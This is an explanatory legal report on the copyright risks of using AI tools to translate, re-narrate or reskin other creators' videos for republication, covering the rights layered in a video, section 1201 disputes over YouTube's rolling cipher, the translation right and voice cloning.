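# Copyright risk in using AI to translate, re-narrate or restyle other people's videos for republication

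## How other people's videos are remade with AI, and what copyright protects in them

Remaking a video with AI means using machine-learning tools to change the language, voice, wording or pictures of someone else's published video, then publishing the result as a new video, usually on YouTube, TikTok, Instagram or Facebook. People copied videos long before these tools existed, but a convincing foreign dub used to require a translator, an actor and a studio, and replacing the person on screen required a visual-effects company. One person can now do both at home with cheap software. In this report, the original is the source video, the person or company that made it is the source creator, and whoever remakes it is the repurposer.

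Suppose a source creator who lives in the United States makes a ten-minute video in English explaining the Great Fire of London of 1666. The creator writes a script of about 1,500 words, films the streets of the City of London, appears in several shots, reads the script aloud, edits the video and adds licensed background music. A repurposer wants to publish the video in Spanish, with a reworded script, or with a different person on screen.

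### From source video to new upload

People who remake others' videos first use public counts of views and likes to make a shortlist. *多位欧美创作者原创视频遭AI篡改* (2026), an article in the Beijing daily 新京报 about BBC reporting, cites Tina Kendall, who studies internet culture at Anglia Ruskin University in England. She describes accounts that look for videos with proven appeal and then copy them with automatic tools. Finding out what people will watch is an expensive part of making videos, and the source creator has already done this.

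Next, the repurposer downloads the source video. When someone watches on a platform, the player normally discards the stream as it plays, but a download leaves a lasting copy of the pictures and sound on the repurposer's disk.

Speech-recognition software then transcribes the soundtrack, normally with a time stamp for each phrase so that a new voice can start and stop where the old one did. For the Great Fire video, the transcript matches the original script, apart from any misheard names. A language model translates the transcript or uses it to write a new script in the same language. That new script can range from a light paraphrase to a fresh account of the same events, and the difference matters a good deal in copyright law. Text-to-speech software reads the result aloud in a stock voice or, given a sample of the source creator's speech, in an imitation of that person's voice. Some tools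 also redraw the speaker's lips to match the new audio.

A repurposer can keep the original footage, put other footage under the new voice, or feed the source footage to a video model together with an image of a new character. The model then draws the new character with the original person's pose and movement. Βλαχάκης (2026), in *AI reskinning*, describes a Higgsfield AI product that lets a user upload any video file and change the character, the location or the merchandise while the rest of the shot stays untouched. Such software is now an ordinary commercial product. Higgsfield recently raised $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion, with the chipmaker Nvidia among the investors.

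In the last step, the operator combines the new sound, pictures, subtitles and title, then uploads the finished video to one or more platforms. The whole process can be very short. The operator of one Facebook page described his work to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism as "copy-paste", in remarks that DESIblitz reprints. He said he took protest videos from Twitter or TikTok and put them on Facebook. He also searched for trending topics and pasted summaries of them into video tools, which gave him AI-made visuals and captions within minutes.

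### Dubs, re-narrations and reskins

Few people who remake videos need every step. A copied dance has no words to transcribe, and a dubbed lecture can keep all its visuals. Three practices account for most remakes, and they differ in which parts of the source video they keep.

A translated dub replaces the language and the voice but keeps the footage, the order and the meaning of every sentence. The Spanish version of the Great Fire video is still ten minutes long, with the same shots at the same moments.

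Re-narration retells a video's content with a new script or a new voice, with or without the original footage. At one extreme, the TikTok copies in Michigan Public's *This TikTok video is fake* (2025) kept a real creator's exact words but had a different speaker say them. At the other, a repurposer might take only the information about the fire from the Great Fire video, then write and illustrate a new account.

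In reskinning, AI replaces the person or the visual style but keeps the action, timing and setting. Βλαχάκης notes that the joke, choreography and background are usually copied intact. A creator interviewed in Tom's Guide's *Inside the dark market stealing real identities online* found her voice, body, outfit and background in a stranger's video, with only the face changed. According to Tom's Guide, trust is "expensive to build, but cheap to clone", so a copier does better to start from a real person's clip than to generate a synthetic human from nothing.

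Some videos combine these forms. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) documents a network of at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that did roughly the reverse of reskinning. The network kept the faces of real influencers but gave them AI voices and redrawn lips to read scripts about the US-Canada trade war. From 7 August 2026, it posted 3,201 videos, which drew 22.1 million views. Its content was political, so not all copying is done for money.

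### How copying accounts earn

Usually, though, the motive is money. BBC Verify, the British broadcaster's fact-checking team, published an investigation of reskinning accounts on 22 November 2026. Βλαχάκης reports that Kendall identifies three sources of income: the platforms' payment programmes, subscription pages with adult content, and the promotion of meme coins.

Platforms pay eligible accounts according to the audience they bring, so a copy that attracts views can earn money. It may even earn more than the original. 新京报 mentions a reskinned dance that reached several million views and overtook its source.

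Some accounts use copied videos to advertise paid subscriptions. The free clips build a following for a character who does not exist, and a link takes followers to a site where they pay for access. Bot Mutiny's *Comedians Say Meta Allows AI Accounts Copying Jokes* (2026), a summary of reporting by WIRED, describes an Instagram account with 250,000 followers that repeated a comedian's joke down to the "ums" and "ahs". The video advertised a web address that redirected to adult content on Fanvue, a subscription platform. In 404 Media's *AI influencers are deepfaking their faces onto real women's bodies*, a tipster describes a similar method, in which someone put AI-generated faces on clips by OnlyFans performers and linked the new Instagram accounts to dummy accounts on OnlyFans.

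Meme coins are cryptocurrencies that get their value from jokes and attention, and most have no other use. Early holders gain if enough followers buy and push the price up. So an audience is valuable to a coin's promoter even if nobody pays for a video.

Kendall's list leaves out some smaller ways of making money. 新京报 reports that the account behind the reskinned dance also promoted courses on making money from AI-generated content. Borg (2026) found in *It was identical. Same room, same guitar, same movements* that fraudsters have used guitarists' clips, with the player replaced, to take money from fans. An industry also sells templates and stock clips to people who hope to make a living from recycled videos. The influencers in 404 Media's *Inside the world of TikTok spammers* talk of $10,000 a month in passive income. That figure is best read as a sales pitch, and none of this reporting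 shows what a typical copying account earns. The BBC found that some copiers only want laughs or attention.

Liability for copyright infringement does not depend on any of these motives, so a repurposer who earns nothing can still infringe. Profit matters mainly in a fair use defence and in the amount a court awards.

### The layers of rights in one video

In the United States, copyright arises when an author fixes an original work in some lasting form, such as a saved video file. Many other countries, including France, Germany and Japan, protect most works as soon as they are created, even if no one has recorded them. Copyright doesn't require a notice or registration, but the owner of an American work needs a registration before suing over it in a US court.

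A video combines several copyrighted works. The largest is the audiovisual work, which the US Copyright Act defines as a series of related images together with any accompanying sounds. The script is a separate literary work. The music adds two more copyrights, one in the composition (melody, harmony, lyrics) and one in the recording.

In American law, the statutory definition of a "sound recording" excludes sounds that accompany an audiovisual work, so the narration in the Great Fire video counts as part of the audiovisual work. The music is still a separate sound recording because it existed as a recording before the video did.

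For the example, assuming that the source creator worked alone, ownership looks like this:

| Layer | In the Great Fire video | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|
| Audiovisual work | The creator's own footage, as edited, with its soundtrack | The source creator |
| Script | About 1,500 written words | The source creator |
| Spoken narration | The script as the creator reads it | The source creator, as part of the audiovisual work |
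| Musical composition | The tune under the narration | The composer or a music publisher |
| Music recording | The track the creator licensed | A record label or music library |
| Performance | The creator's delivery on camera | No separate US copyright; a performer's right in many other countries |
| Facts | Dates, places, causes, the death toll | Nobody |

If other people helped make the video, the source creator may not own all the rights. An employee's work on it belongs to the employer. A freelance editor or narrator may own a share of the rights, or a separate right in the contribution, unless a signed document says otherwise, and many small channels have never signed one. The music licence covers only the source creator's use of the track in this video, so a Spanish dub that keeps the music needs permission from the music's owners as well as from the source creator.

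Countries differ most in how they protect performances. In *Garcia v. Google* (2015), the full bench of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that an actress was unlikely to have her own copyright in a five-second performance used in an anti-Islamic film with another voice dubbed over hers. The EU, the UK, China and Japan all give performers rights in recordings of their performances, though film contracts often transfer those rights to the producer. EU law also gives a film's producer a right in the recording itself, even if the shots are not creative. None of these jurisdictions treats a face or a voice, apart from any recording, as a work of authorship, but other laws cover them, including the American right of publicity.

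Creators of source videos also use AI, which can leave parts of their videos without copyright protection. A federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that US copyright requires a human author. If the creator of the Great Fire video had generated the burning skyline with a short prompt, that shot might be free to copy, but the script and the edit would still be protected. Chinese courts have been more willing to recognise copyright in AI-generated work. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court did so for an image because the user had made enough choices in producing it.

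### What the owner alone may do

US law reserves certain acts to the copyright owner, and anyone else needs permission for them unless an exception applies. The four most relevant to video are copying the work, making derivative works from it, distributing copies to the public, and performing it in public, which includes streaming it to viewers at home.

Each step in making and publishing a remade video involves at least one of these rights. Saving the file copies the audiovisual work, and a transcript copies the script. A Spanish version is a derivative work; the statute's list of examples begins with "translation" and ends with any form in which a work may be "recast, transformed, or adapted." The upload makes another copy on the platform's servers, and every play is a public performance. Violating any one of these rights is infringement, so an original translation does not make an unlicensed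 upload lawful.

The repurposer also gains little copyright in the remade video. The author of a lawful derivative work owns the copyright in whatever that author added. The US statute withholds copyright from any part of a new work that uses the earlier one unlawfully, and purely machine-made additions also conflict with the requirement of a human author. Someone who dubs a video unlawfully therefore has a weak claim against anyone who copies the dub.

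Other countries divide these rights a little differently. Putting a video online falls under a right of communication to the public in the EU and the UK, a right of communication through information networks in China, and a right of public transmission in Japan. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, requires all of them to give authors control over translations.

### Facts, ideas and expression

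None of these rights covers what a video teaches. Copyright protects expression, the particular way an author has put something, and leaves facts, ideas, methods and theories free for anyone to use. For example, anyone may say that the Great Fire started in Thomas Farriner's bakery in Pudding Lane and that a strong east wind drove it through the city, even if they learned this from the source video.

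Copyright doesn't protect a fact, even if the source creator spent months in the archives finding it. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a dispute over a telephone directory, the US Supreme Court held that hard work alone does not earn a copyright. Copyright can protect the way an author selects or arranges facts if it shows some originality, but the protection covers only that selection or arrangement.

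American courts have allowed a lot of copying from works of history. A. A. Hoehling wrote a book arguing that a crew member had sabotaged the airship *Hindenburg*, and Universal later released a film built on the same theory. The federal appeals court in New York ruled for the studio in 1980, holding that copyright does not protect historical events, explanations of them, or the stock scenes that any telling would include. A creator whose video blames the Lord Mayor's indecision for the destruction of London in the Great Fire therefore cannot stop other channels from making the same argument.

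The source creator owns the wording, the comparisons, the jokes, the shots and the edit. Structure is only partly protected. Anyone may tell the story of the fire in chronological order. Suppose instead that the video runs backwards, from the cooling ruins to the baker's oven, stopping at a dozen points the creator chose. Others may also tell the story backwards, but a rival video with the same dozen stops in the same order begins to copy the creator's expression. Judge Learned Hand wrote of the line between idea and expression in *Nichols v. Universal* (1930) that "nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can", and his remark still holds.

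Japan's Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in 2001, in a case unusually close to re-narration. The narration of a television programme followed the opening of a book about a town and its folk song. The court found no infringement because the two shared only facts, ideas or commonplace phrasing.

### Substantial similarity

One of the two questions about copying that an American court asks in an infringement case is whether the defendant worked from the source at all. The claimant can prove this with direct evidence, or by showing both that the defendant had access to the work and that the similarities are too unusual to be a coincidence. AI remakes rarely leave much doubt, because details such as a matching room or a copied "um" are hard to explain any other way.

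The other question is whether the defendant took enough protected expression, a test called substantial similarity. Courts word it differently. The Ninth Circuit first compares the protected elements one by one, often with experts, and then leaves the overall impression to the jury. Federal courts in New York ask whether an ordinary observer would take one work for a copy of the other, and they require a more discerning observer when a work mixes protected and unprotected material. A history explainer is such a work. Its facts are excluded from the comparison, which makes a loose retelling hard to challenge but doesn't help someone who has kept the original footage.

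No fixed percentage or number of seconds determines whether a copy infringes, although people who repurpose videos tell each other that changing thirty per cent or staying under a certain length is enough. Courts consider both how much the defendant took and how important it was. Adding new material does not excuse the copying. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1936 that a plagiarist gains nothing by showing how much of his work he did not pirate. The threshold in EU law is low. In *Infopaq* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that an extract of eleven words can be protected if those words express the author's own intellectual creation. UK legislation uses the term "substantial part", which judges also measure more by quality than by length.

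### Credit, disclaimers and free viewing

Many reposted videos name the source or say that the uploader intends no infringement. Neither statement replaces the copyright owner's permission. In much of Europe, and in China and Japan, authors also have a separate right to be named, so leaving out the credit can be a second wrong, but including it does not make up for the missing permission. A disclaimer of intent is weaker still, because an infringer's good faith is no defence to civil liability in the United States. Good faith can reduce the damages, but a disclaimer that shows the uploader knew the video belonged to someone else may well increase them.

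The fact that a video is free to watch misleads more people than either of these. The source creator who posts the Great Fire video on YouTube lets the public watch it there but keeps the copyright. YouTube's terms license other users to reuse uploaded videos only as far as a feature of the service enables it. That covers embedding the video on a web page, but not saving the file, dubbing it and posting it on another channel. A repurposer without wider permission needs an exception, such as fair use in the United States.

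## Downloading and transcribing the source video

Remaking a video normally starts with downloading it, which raises three separate legal questions. The downloaded file is a copy and may infringe copyright. Downloading may also breach the platform's terms of service, which is a matter of contract. Finally, the download software may have bypassed a technical barrier, which can be unlawful under Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 even if the copying itself is lawful.

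### The saved file

The U.S. statutory definition of a copy covers any material object that holds a work in lasting form "by any method now known or later developed" (quoted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Ruling on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, 2022). A file on a disk qualifies, even if nobody else ever opens it.

People who download videos sometimes rely on *Sony v. Universal* (1984), in which the US Supreme Court held that taping television programmes at home to watch later was fair use. A repurposer downloads the Great Fire video to make a new publication from it, not just to watch it later, so the legality of the download largely depends on whether that publication is lawful.

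Source creators rarely learn how a copier got the file unless they sue. Record companies sued Suno, which makes an AI music generator, accusing it of copying their recordings to train its model. They found out only in May 2025, when Suno answered a formal written question, that it had downloaded the audio from YouTube.

### Platform terms

YouTube's terms forbid users to download or reproduce videos unless the service expressly allows it, or YouTube and any relevant rights holder agree in writing. The offline feature for paying subscribers keeps videos inside YouTube's app, so it doesn't produce an editable file. TikTok lets creators decide whether viewers may save their videos. Saving a video when the creator allows it is within TikTok's rules, but it doesn't give the viewer a licence to dub and republish it.

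YouTube's terms can protect people who embed a video instead of downloading it. The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Richardson v. Townsquare Media, Inc.* describes a media company that embedded a videographer's YouTube interview in two articles. A New York district court held that YouTube's terms permitted this, and the videographer appealed.

Users make this contract with YouTube, so normally only YouTube can enforce it, not the source creator. The simplest penalty is to close the account, and suing for breach is harder. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed the social network X's contract claims against Bright Data, a company that collects web data, partly because they conflicted with copyright law. X was trying to control the copying of posts its users owned.

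### How the rolling cipher works

YouTube's main barrier to downloading is the rolling cipher. The clearest judicial account of it is in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, a ruling in the Suno case by Saylor (2026), a federal judge in Massachusetts. According to the record companies, each video has a visible web address for its page and a hidden one for the file that the player plays. YouTube scrambles the hidden address with an algorithm that it changes from time to time.

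Yout, a website that saves YouTube videos for its users, gave a similar account in its own lawsuit. Without the viewer noticing, YouTube sends the browser a small program, and the browser runs it to work out a "signature value" and sends that value back. The stream then starts. A download tool such as youtube-dl or its successor yt-dlp takes the browser's place and saves the stream instead of playing it.

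Yout also stressed that YouTube doesn't encrypt the videos themselves, as studios do with films on DVD, and that nobody needs a password or secret key to play them. A patient user can save the picture and sound separately through a menu in Chrome. Companies accused of bypassing the cipher rely heavily on this difference from DVDs.

### Access controls and copy controls

Section 1201 distinguishes between two kinds of barrier. An access control governs whether someone can reach a work at all, as a paywall does. A copy control lets people reach the work but hinders them from copying it. The statute treats the two differently:

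| Barrier | Bypassing it | Supplying tools to bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Unlawful under section 1201(a)(1) | Unlawful under section 1201(a)(2) |
| Copy control | Not unlawful under section 1201 | Unlawful under section 1201(b) |

Congress didn't ban the act of bypassing a copy control because someone who does so and then copies the work is already liable for ordinary infringement. If the rolling cipher is only a copy control, a repurposer doesn't violate section 1201 by running yt-dlp, though whoever supplies the tool might. If it is also an access control, the repurposer can be liable for the bypass itself.

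Under the statute, a measure controls access if it normally requires "the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to access the work. Both sides can use this wording, because a browser must run a process before a YouTube video plays, but YouTube lets every browser run it for free.

### Cordova v. Huneault

The question arose in a dispute between two ordinary YouTubers, *Cordova v. Huneault*, in the federal district court for northern California. Christopher Cordova runs the channel Denver Metro Audits, and Jonathan Huneault created the channel Frauditor Troll. TechSpot reports that Cordova accused Huneault of using his footage without permission and obtaining it with ripping tools. In his complaint, Cordova described the rolling cipher and said that such tools could decrypt the hidden addresses and make local copies.

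Huneault asked the court to dismiss the circumvention claim, but Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi refused in 2026. She wrote that whether the videos "may be viewed by the public is immaterial" because Cordova's claim concerned measures against unauthorised downloading. This reasoning has a gap, because a measure that lets everyone watch but stops them from downloading sounds very much like a copy control, and section 1201 doesn't forbid users to bypass copy controls.

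Huneault's lawyers also argued that Cordova couldn't prove the use of a ripping tool, since their client, like many others, had used screen-recording software in the past. This may be a good defence. A screen recorder captures what YouTube's own player displays, and Saylor later wrote that using the authorised process is not circumvention, even for someone who lacks permission to use it. One case he cites involved a company that entered a website with someone else's password. DeMarchi didn't decide the point, though, and a screen recording is still a copy that can infringe copyright.

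When a defendant asks for dismissal at this stage, the judge assumes that the claimant's facts are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. DeMarchi therefore did not find that Huneault had ripped anything or that the cipher controls access. Her ruling doesn't bind other judges, and Huneault can still win.

### Yout, Udio and Suno

In the earliest of the main cases, Yout sued in 2020 for a declaration that its service was lawful. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record companies, had told Google that Yout circumvented the rolling cipher, and Google had removed the site from its search results. Judge Stefan Underhill dismissed the suit in September 2022, holding that Yout had not plausibly shown that it did not circumvent YouTube's protections. Yout had to show this because it brought the suit, whereas a source creator who sues a repurposer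 has to show that circumvention took place.

Yout appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Yout argues that access is not restricted because anyone with a browser can watch, while the RIAA answers that a right to watch a stream is not a right to download the file (Van der Sar, 2025, *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers*). Suno and its competitor Udio, which also have an interest in the outcome, filed a brief in support of neither party (*Brief for Amici Curiae Suno, Inc. and Uncharted Labs, Inc.*, 2025). The appeal was still pending in spring 2026, according to TorrentFreak's *Yout.com Hopes Supreme Court's Cox Ruling Helps Its Case; RIAA Disagrees*, and no decision has been reported since.

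Two trial judges have let similar claims by record companies go forward. In *Sony Music v. Uncharted Labs*, a New York case against the company behind Udio, the record companies argued that the cipher controls both access and copying. Judge Hellerstein found their claim plausible in April (*Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). But he also wrote that they hadn't described YouTube's measures well enough in their complaint for him to classify them, and he invited the defendants to raise their argument again once there was evidence.

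Saylor reached the same result in August and gave much fuller reasons. He relied on cases about DVDs, especially *Disney v. VidAngel* (2017), in which a company had decrypted discs with unlicensed software. VidAngel could lawfully have watched the films on a licensed player, but the Ninth Circuit held that this did not authorize it to decrypt the discs in another way. Suno argued that YouTube, unlike a DVD, is free and open to all. Saylor answered that, by this logic, disc encryption would stop being an access control if the studios gave away a player with every disc.

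Suno's best precedent was *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a dispute over printer cartridges. Anyone who bought a Lexmark printer could read its software directly from the printer's memory, without going through the check that Lexmark called an access control. The Sixth Circuit held that the check therefore didn't control access to the software. Saylor considered YouTube different because nobody had suggested a ready way to reach the recordings except through the player.

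He left open whether the download tools decipher the address with a key that YouTube issues, which would count as using the authorised process, or bypass the cipher altogether. Yout's description favours the tools, because they do much the same thing as a browser. But VidAngel lost because only licensed players were supposed to have the keys. The answer will probably depend on technical evidence that no judge in these cases has yet weighed.

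### Creators against AI developers

YouTubers have brought similar claims against companies that train video generators. The claimants include Ted Entertainment, which runs the h3h3 Productions channel, and Matt Fisher, who makes golf videos. They accuse the companies of scraping YouTube, which means using software to download its videos in bulk.

The YouTubers suing ByteDance, which Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* describes as the owner of TikTok, claim only circumvention. Most creators never register their videos, and a claim under section 1201 doesn't require registration, as an infringement suit over an American work does. Section 1201 could therefore also help a creator whose unregistered video someone has ripped and dubbed, and it carries its own damages for each act of circumvention.

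ByteDance (2026) argued that YouTube's cipher does not control access to videos, because anyone can watch them and the cipher scrambles only the address of the file. An encrypted DVD, by contrast, is unintelligible until a player decrypts it. The company compared the cipher to the lock on a cinema's projection booth, which controls access to the reel while the audience watches the film. It added that if every obstacle to downloading were an access control, streaming services would have hardly any copy controls left, and Congress's distinction between the two would lose its meaning. It also objected that YouTube, not the creators, owns and runs the barriers.

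The projection booth comparison is a fair answer to the DVD cases, but it wasn't enough to end the suit. On 2 October 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley let the case continue, finding it plausible that ByteDance had harmed the creators and had circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections. MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026) reports that Judge Andre Birotte had already ruled against Snap in August. Apple lost a similar argument by mid-October, according to MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026), and Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says* reports the same result in New York for Runway, which sells AI video tools. Like the ruling in *Cordova*, these four rulings only allow the claims to proceed. Nvidia and Amazon have also asked for dismissal.

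Some section 1201 claims fail at this stage. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed a claim based on OpenAI's disregard of robots.txt, a file site owners use to ask automated visitors to stay away. The file doesn't block access. The rolling cipher is a stronger basis for a claim because software has to do something to get past it.

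### Does circumvention need a link to infringement?

The lawyer Kieran McCarthy thinks the *Cordova* ruling sets a bad precedent. In *This Week in the "DMCA Eating Copyright Law"*, he points out that websites now deliver nearly everything through signed addresses, expiring tokens and encryption. If these count as access controls, a platform can use federal law to enforce its preferences about how people use public material, and ordinary data collection could be treated as circumvention.

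He relies on two decisions of the Federal Circuit, an appeals court that mostly hears patent cases. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a maker of garage-door openers sued a company whose universal remote control worked with its openers. The court rejected the claim because section 1201 covers only circumvention reasonably connected to a right that copyright protects, and homeowners are entitled to open their own garage doors. *Storage Technology v. Custom Hardware* (2005) applied the same rule to a repair company that had bypassed a lock on the maintenance software of data-storage machines.

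The Ninth Circuit rejected that rule in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about software that played *World of Warcraft* automatically. The court found no such requirement in the statute's text and concluded that Congress had created a new right against circumvention, separate from copyright infringement. Federal trial judges in California have to follow *MDY*, so DeMarchi could not have adopted *Chamberlain*.

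McCarthy's objection matters most for researchers, critics and other people whose final use is lawful. It does little for someone who rips a video to publish an unlicensed dub, because that bypass leads directly to infringement and would probably satisfy *Chamberlain* as well. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a New York judge left the disagreement between the appeals courts unresolved in July 2026 because Reddit had shown a link to infringement anyway. Reddit had sued over the scraping of its posts from Google's search results.

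### Fair use and circumvention

Fair use probably doesn't excuse circumvention. Section 1201 leaves defences to copyright infringement, "including fair use", unaffected, but in *Universal v. Corley* (2001), a case about DVD-decryption software, the Second Circuit read this as preserving fair use only against infringement claims. The Ninth Circuit left the question open in *MDY*. A critic could therefore have a good defence for using clips in a review and still be liable for ripping the video. This is why ByteDance complains that a suit based on section 1201 alone would deprive it of a fair use defence.

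The record companies suing Udio argue in *Record co response to Udio motion to dismiss* (2025) that the purpose of a bypass does not matter and that their reading does not eliminate fair use. People can sometimes get the material in other ways, such as screen recording, though perhaps at lower quality.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions from the ban on bypassing access controls. The current ones cover short portions of films and videos used for criticism or comment in documentaries and noncommercial videos, among other uses. A full-length dub doesn't qualify, and a channel that earns advertising money will have trouble showing that its videos are noncommercial.

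### The Hamburg litigation

European law largely avoids the American argument over whether the rolling cipher controls access or only copying. A 2001 EU directive requires member states to ban circumvention of effective technical measures, and its definition of those measures expressly includes copy controls, so a German court doesn't have to decide which kind of control the cipher is.

Record companies sued Uberspace, which hosted youtube-dl's official website, under this law in Hamburg. They won, and the Hamburg Court of Appeal rejected Uberspace's appeal in November 2024. Van der Sar's *IFPI Wants Open Source YouTube Downloader yt-dlp on EU Piracy Watch List* reports that the court held Uberspace liable for aiding and abetting circumvention. In the United States, the code-hosting site GitHub removed youtube-dl in 2020 after a complaint from the RIAA, then restored it within weeks and set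 up a $1 million fund to defend developers.

Yt-dlp remains freely available despite the Hamburg rulings. In September 2026, the music industry group IFPI asked the European Commission to put it on a piracy watch list. IFPI also named AI apps such as Rythmix, which turns a pasted YouTube link into a cover song with a cloned voice. IFPI treats such apps as ripping tools too, even though their users may never see a downloaded file.

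### The transcript

A transcript is a copy of the words spoken in the source video. Turning speech into text and mishearing a few names don't make it a new work. It is a copy even if the creator spoke without a script, because the recording put the words into lasting form.

Making a transcript is enough to engage the reproduction right, even if the repurposer never publishes it. Copying the text from the transcript panel that YouTube shows for many videos avoids the question of ripping the video file, but the saved text is still a copy.

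A full transcript of the Great Fire video copies all the narration, even if the person making it only wants the facts, so it needs permission or a defence such as fair use. Notes that record only the facts don't need permission or a defence.

*Sega v. Accolade* (1992) offers some support for that defence. The Ninth Circuit excused a games company that had privately copied Sega's software to learn how to make compatible games, because it had no other way to study the unprotected parts. A repurposer has a weaker case, because they could have watched the video and taken notes. Still, a private transcript that leads to an independent script does the source creator little harm. *Sega* doesn't help a repurposer who translates the transcript line by line, because they are using it for its expression.

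## Translating the speech and dubbing it with an AI voice

Of the ways to reuse a video's transcript, translation is the least open to legal argument. The voice that reads the translation in a dub raises harder questions.

### The translation right

The Berne Convention, which has more than 180 members, gives authors the "exclusive right of making and of authorizing the translation of their works", as quoted in IPPT's *Article 8*. The right lasts as long as the copyright. The original 1886 treaty protected authors against unlicensed translations for only ten years, and the full term came in 1908.

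A claimant in an American court relies on the Copyright Act instead of the treaty. Section 101 defines translations as derivative works, and section 106(2) gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to "prepare" them. According to the committee report on the 1976 Act, preparing an adaptation can infringe even if nobody records it. Someone who relays another person's live stream with a simultaneous Spanish voice therefore can't rely on the translation being unrecorded. Live dubbing is becoming an ordinary feature, and YouTube announced its own version for live streams in September 2026 (Qureshi, 2026, *Made On YouTube 2026 Event Unveils Major AI Upgrades*).

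Factual works get this protection too. In *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), a company sold English "abstracts" of Japanese business news. The Second Circuit found that most of the disputed abstracts were close to direct translations. It held that those infringed copyright and were not fair use, even though anyone could have reported the same news.

Suppose the Great Fire script contains the line "London went to bed built of timber and woke up as kindling." A language model might turn it into "Londres se acostó hecha de madera y se despertó convertida en leña." The Spanish keeps the source creator's image and joke, even though the two sentences share only the name of the city. A Spanish sentence saying that the fire began in a bakery on 2 September 1666 repeats only facts. A full dub contains both kinds of sentence, in the source creator's order, so the facts in it don't make it lawful.

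Using AI doesn't change any of this. Infringement doesn't depend on skill or effort, and the statute defines a derivative work by its relation to the earlier work, regardless of how it was made. The person republishing the video still chose it, ordered the translation and uploaded the result. No American court has yet decided a case about an AI dub of a stranger's video, but the law on this point is already fairly clear.

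Dubbing software may follow the source more closely than a human translator would. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining auto dubbing*, traces the usual design to a 2020 paper by Amazon researchers. Each translated sentence has to take roughly as long as the original, so the researchers' system produced translations of a chosen length and aligned them with the rhythm of the original speech. A repurposer who uses such a tool will have trouble claiming to have written an independent Spanish account.

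### Subtitles without a dub

A subtitle file contains only lines of text and the times at which a player should show them. Fansubbers, the fans who write these files for foreign films and series, have often hoped that they aren't infringing copyright because the files contain no pictures or sound.

BREIN, the Dutch anti-piracy organisation, had been forcing fan subtitling groups to stop, so some Dutch fansubbers raised money, formed the Free Subtitles Foundation and sued BREIN. The Amsterdam District Court rejected all their claims in April 2017. TorrentFreak's *Unauthorized subtitles for movies, TV shows are illegal, court rules* reports that the court required the copyright holders' permission for both making and distributing subtitles. According to The Next Web's *Court rules fan subtitles on TV and movies are illegal* (2017), BREIN had some sympathy for the fansubbers but wouldn't let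 them continue.

TorrentFreak's *Founder of fan-made subtitle site lose copyright infringement appeal* (2018) reports that a Swedish appeal court upheld the copyright conviction of a man who had founded a site for fan-made subtitles. The court sentenced him to probation.

Neither ruling binds judges elsewhere, but both follow from the translation right, because dialogue is protected text with or without the film. If the repurposer keeps the English soundtrack of the Great Fire video and only adds subtitles, Spanish subtitles would still translate the script, and English ones would copy it.

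### The Spanish version, layer by layer

A full dub adds a new voice and usually keeps everything else. The table covers cases where the repurposer has no permission yet and no exception, such as fair use, applies.

| Part of the video | What the Spanish dub does with it | What the repurposer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Footage and edit | Copies every shot in the same order | The source creator's permission |
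| Script | Translates it sentence by sentence | The source creator's permission |
| English narration | Removes it | Nothing further, if none of it remains audible |
| Sound of the voice | Replaces it with a stock voice or a clone | A licence from the tool's maker for a stock voice; in many places, the speaker's consent for a clone |
| Creator's performance on camera | Keeps it, sometimes with redrawn lips | In the EU, the UK, China and Japan, usually the performer's permission too |
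| Background music | Usually keeps it | Licences for both the tune and the recording |
| Facts about the fire | Repeats them | Nothing |

A dubbed video can still contain the original music, which people tend to forget when they think of a dub as only new audio. Dubbing tools separate the speech from the background sound and then, as Rijo explains, mix the new voice with what remains, so the licensed track under the English narration is also under the Spanish one. Replacing it with properly licensed music solves that problem but not the other copyright problems.

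Replacing the footage doesn't remove the copyright risk either. The Spanish narration is still a translation of the script, even if the repurposer plays it over newly filmed shots of London.

Outside the United States, a poor translation can also violate the creator's moral rights. Under the Berne Convention, these include the right to object to changes that harm the author's honour or reputation. Translating the "Pudding" in Pudding Lane as dessert, when it probably refers to butchers' offal, is unlikely to meet that test, but reversing the creator's verdict on the Lord Mayor might. US law gives video makers no general right of this kind.

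### A new voice and the sound-recording right

Under section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act, copyright in a sound recording covers only the actual sounds recorded, so another person may record new sounds that imitate them. A tribute singer can therefore copy a star's delivery closely without infringing the star's recording, but still needs rights in the song.

The stock Spanish voice in the Great Fire dub contains none of the source creator's recorded voice, so it avoids the sound-recording right completely. So does a synthetic English voice that reads the original script word for word. Neither avoids the rights in the script or the footage. Repurposers who think a new voice makes a video "theirs" are wrongly applying a limit on the sound-recording right to the other rights.

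Section 114(b) doesn't fit the example exactly, because the narration in the Great Fire video is part of the audiovisual work, not a separate sound recording. The result should still be the same, because nobody owns a copyright in the mere sound of a voice, and a soundtrack that contains none of the original narration audio doesn't copy that part of the work.

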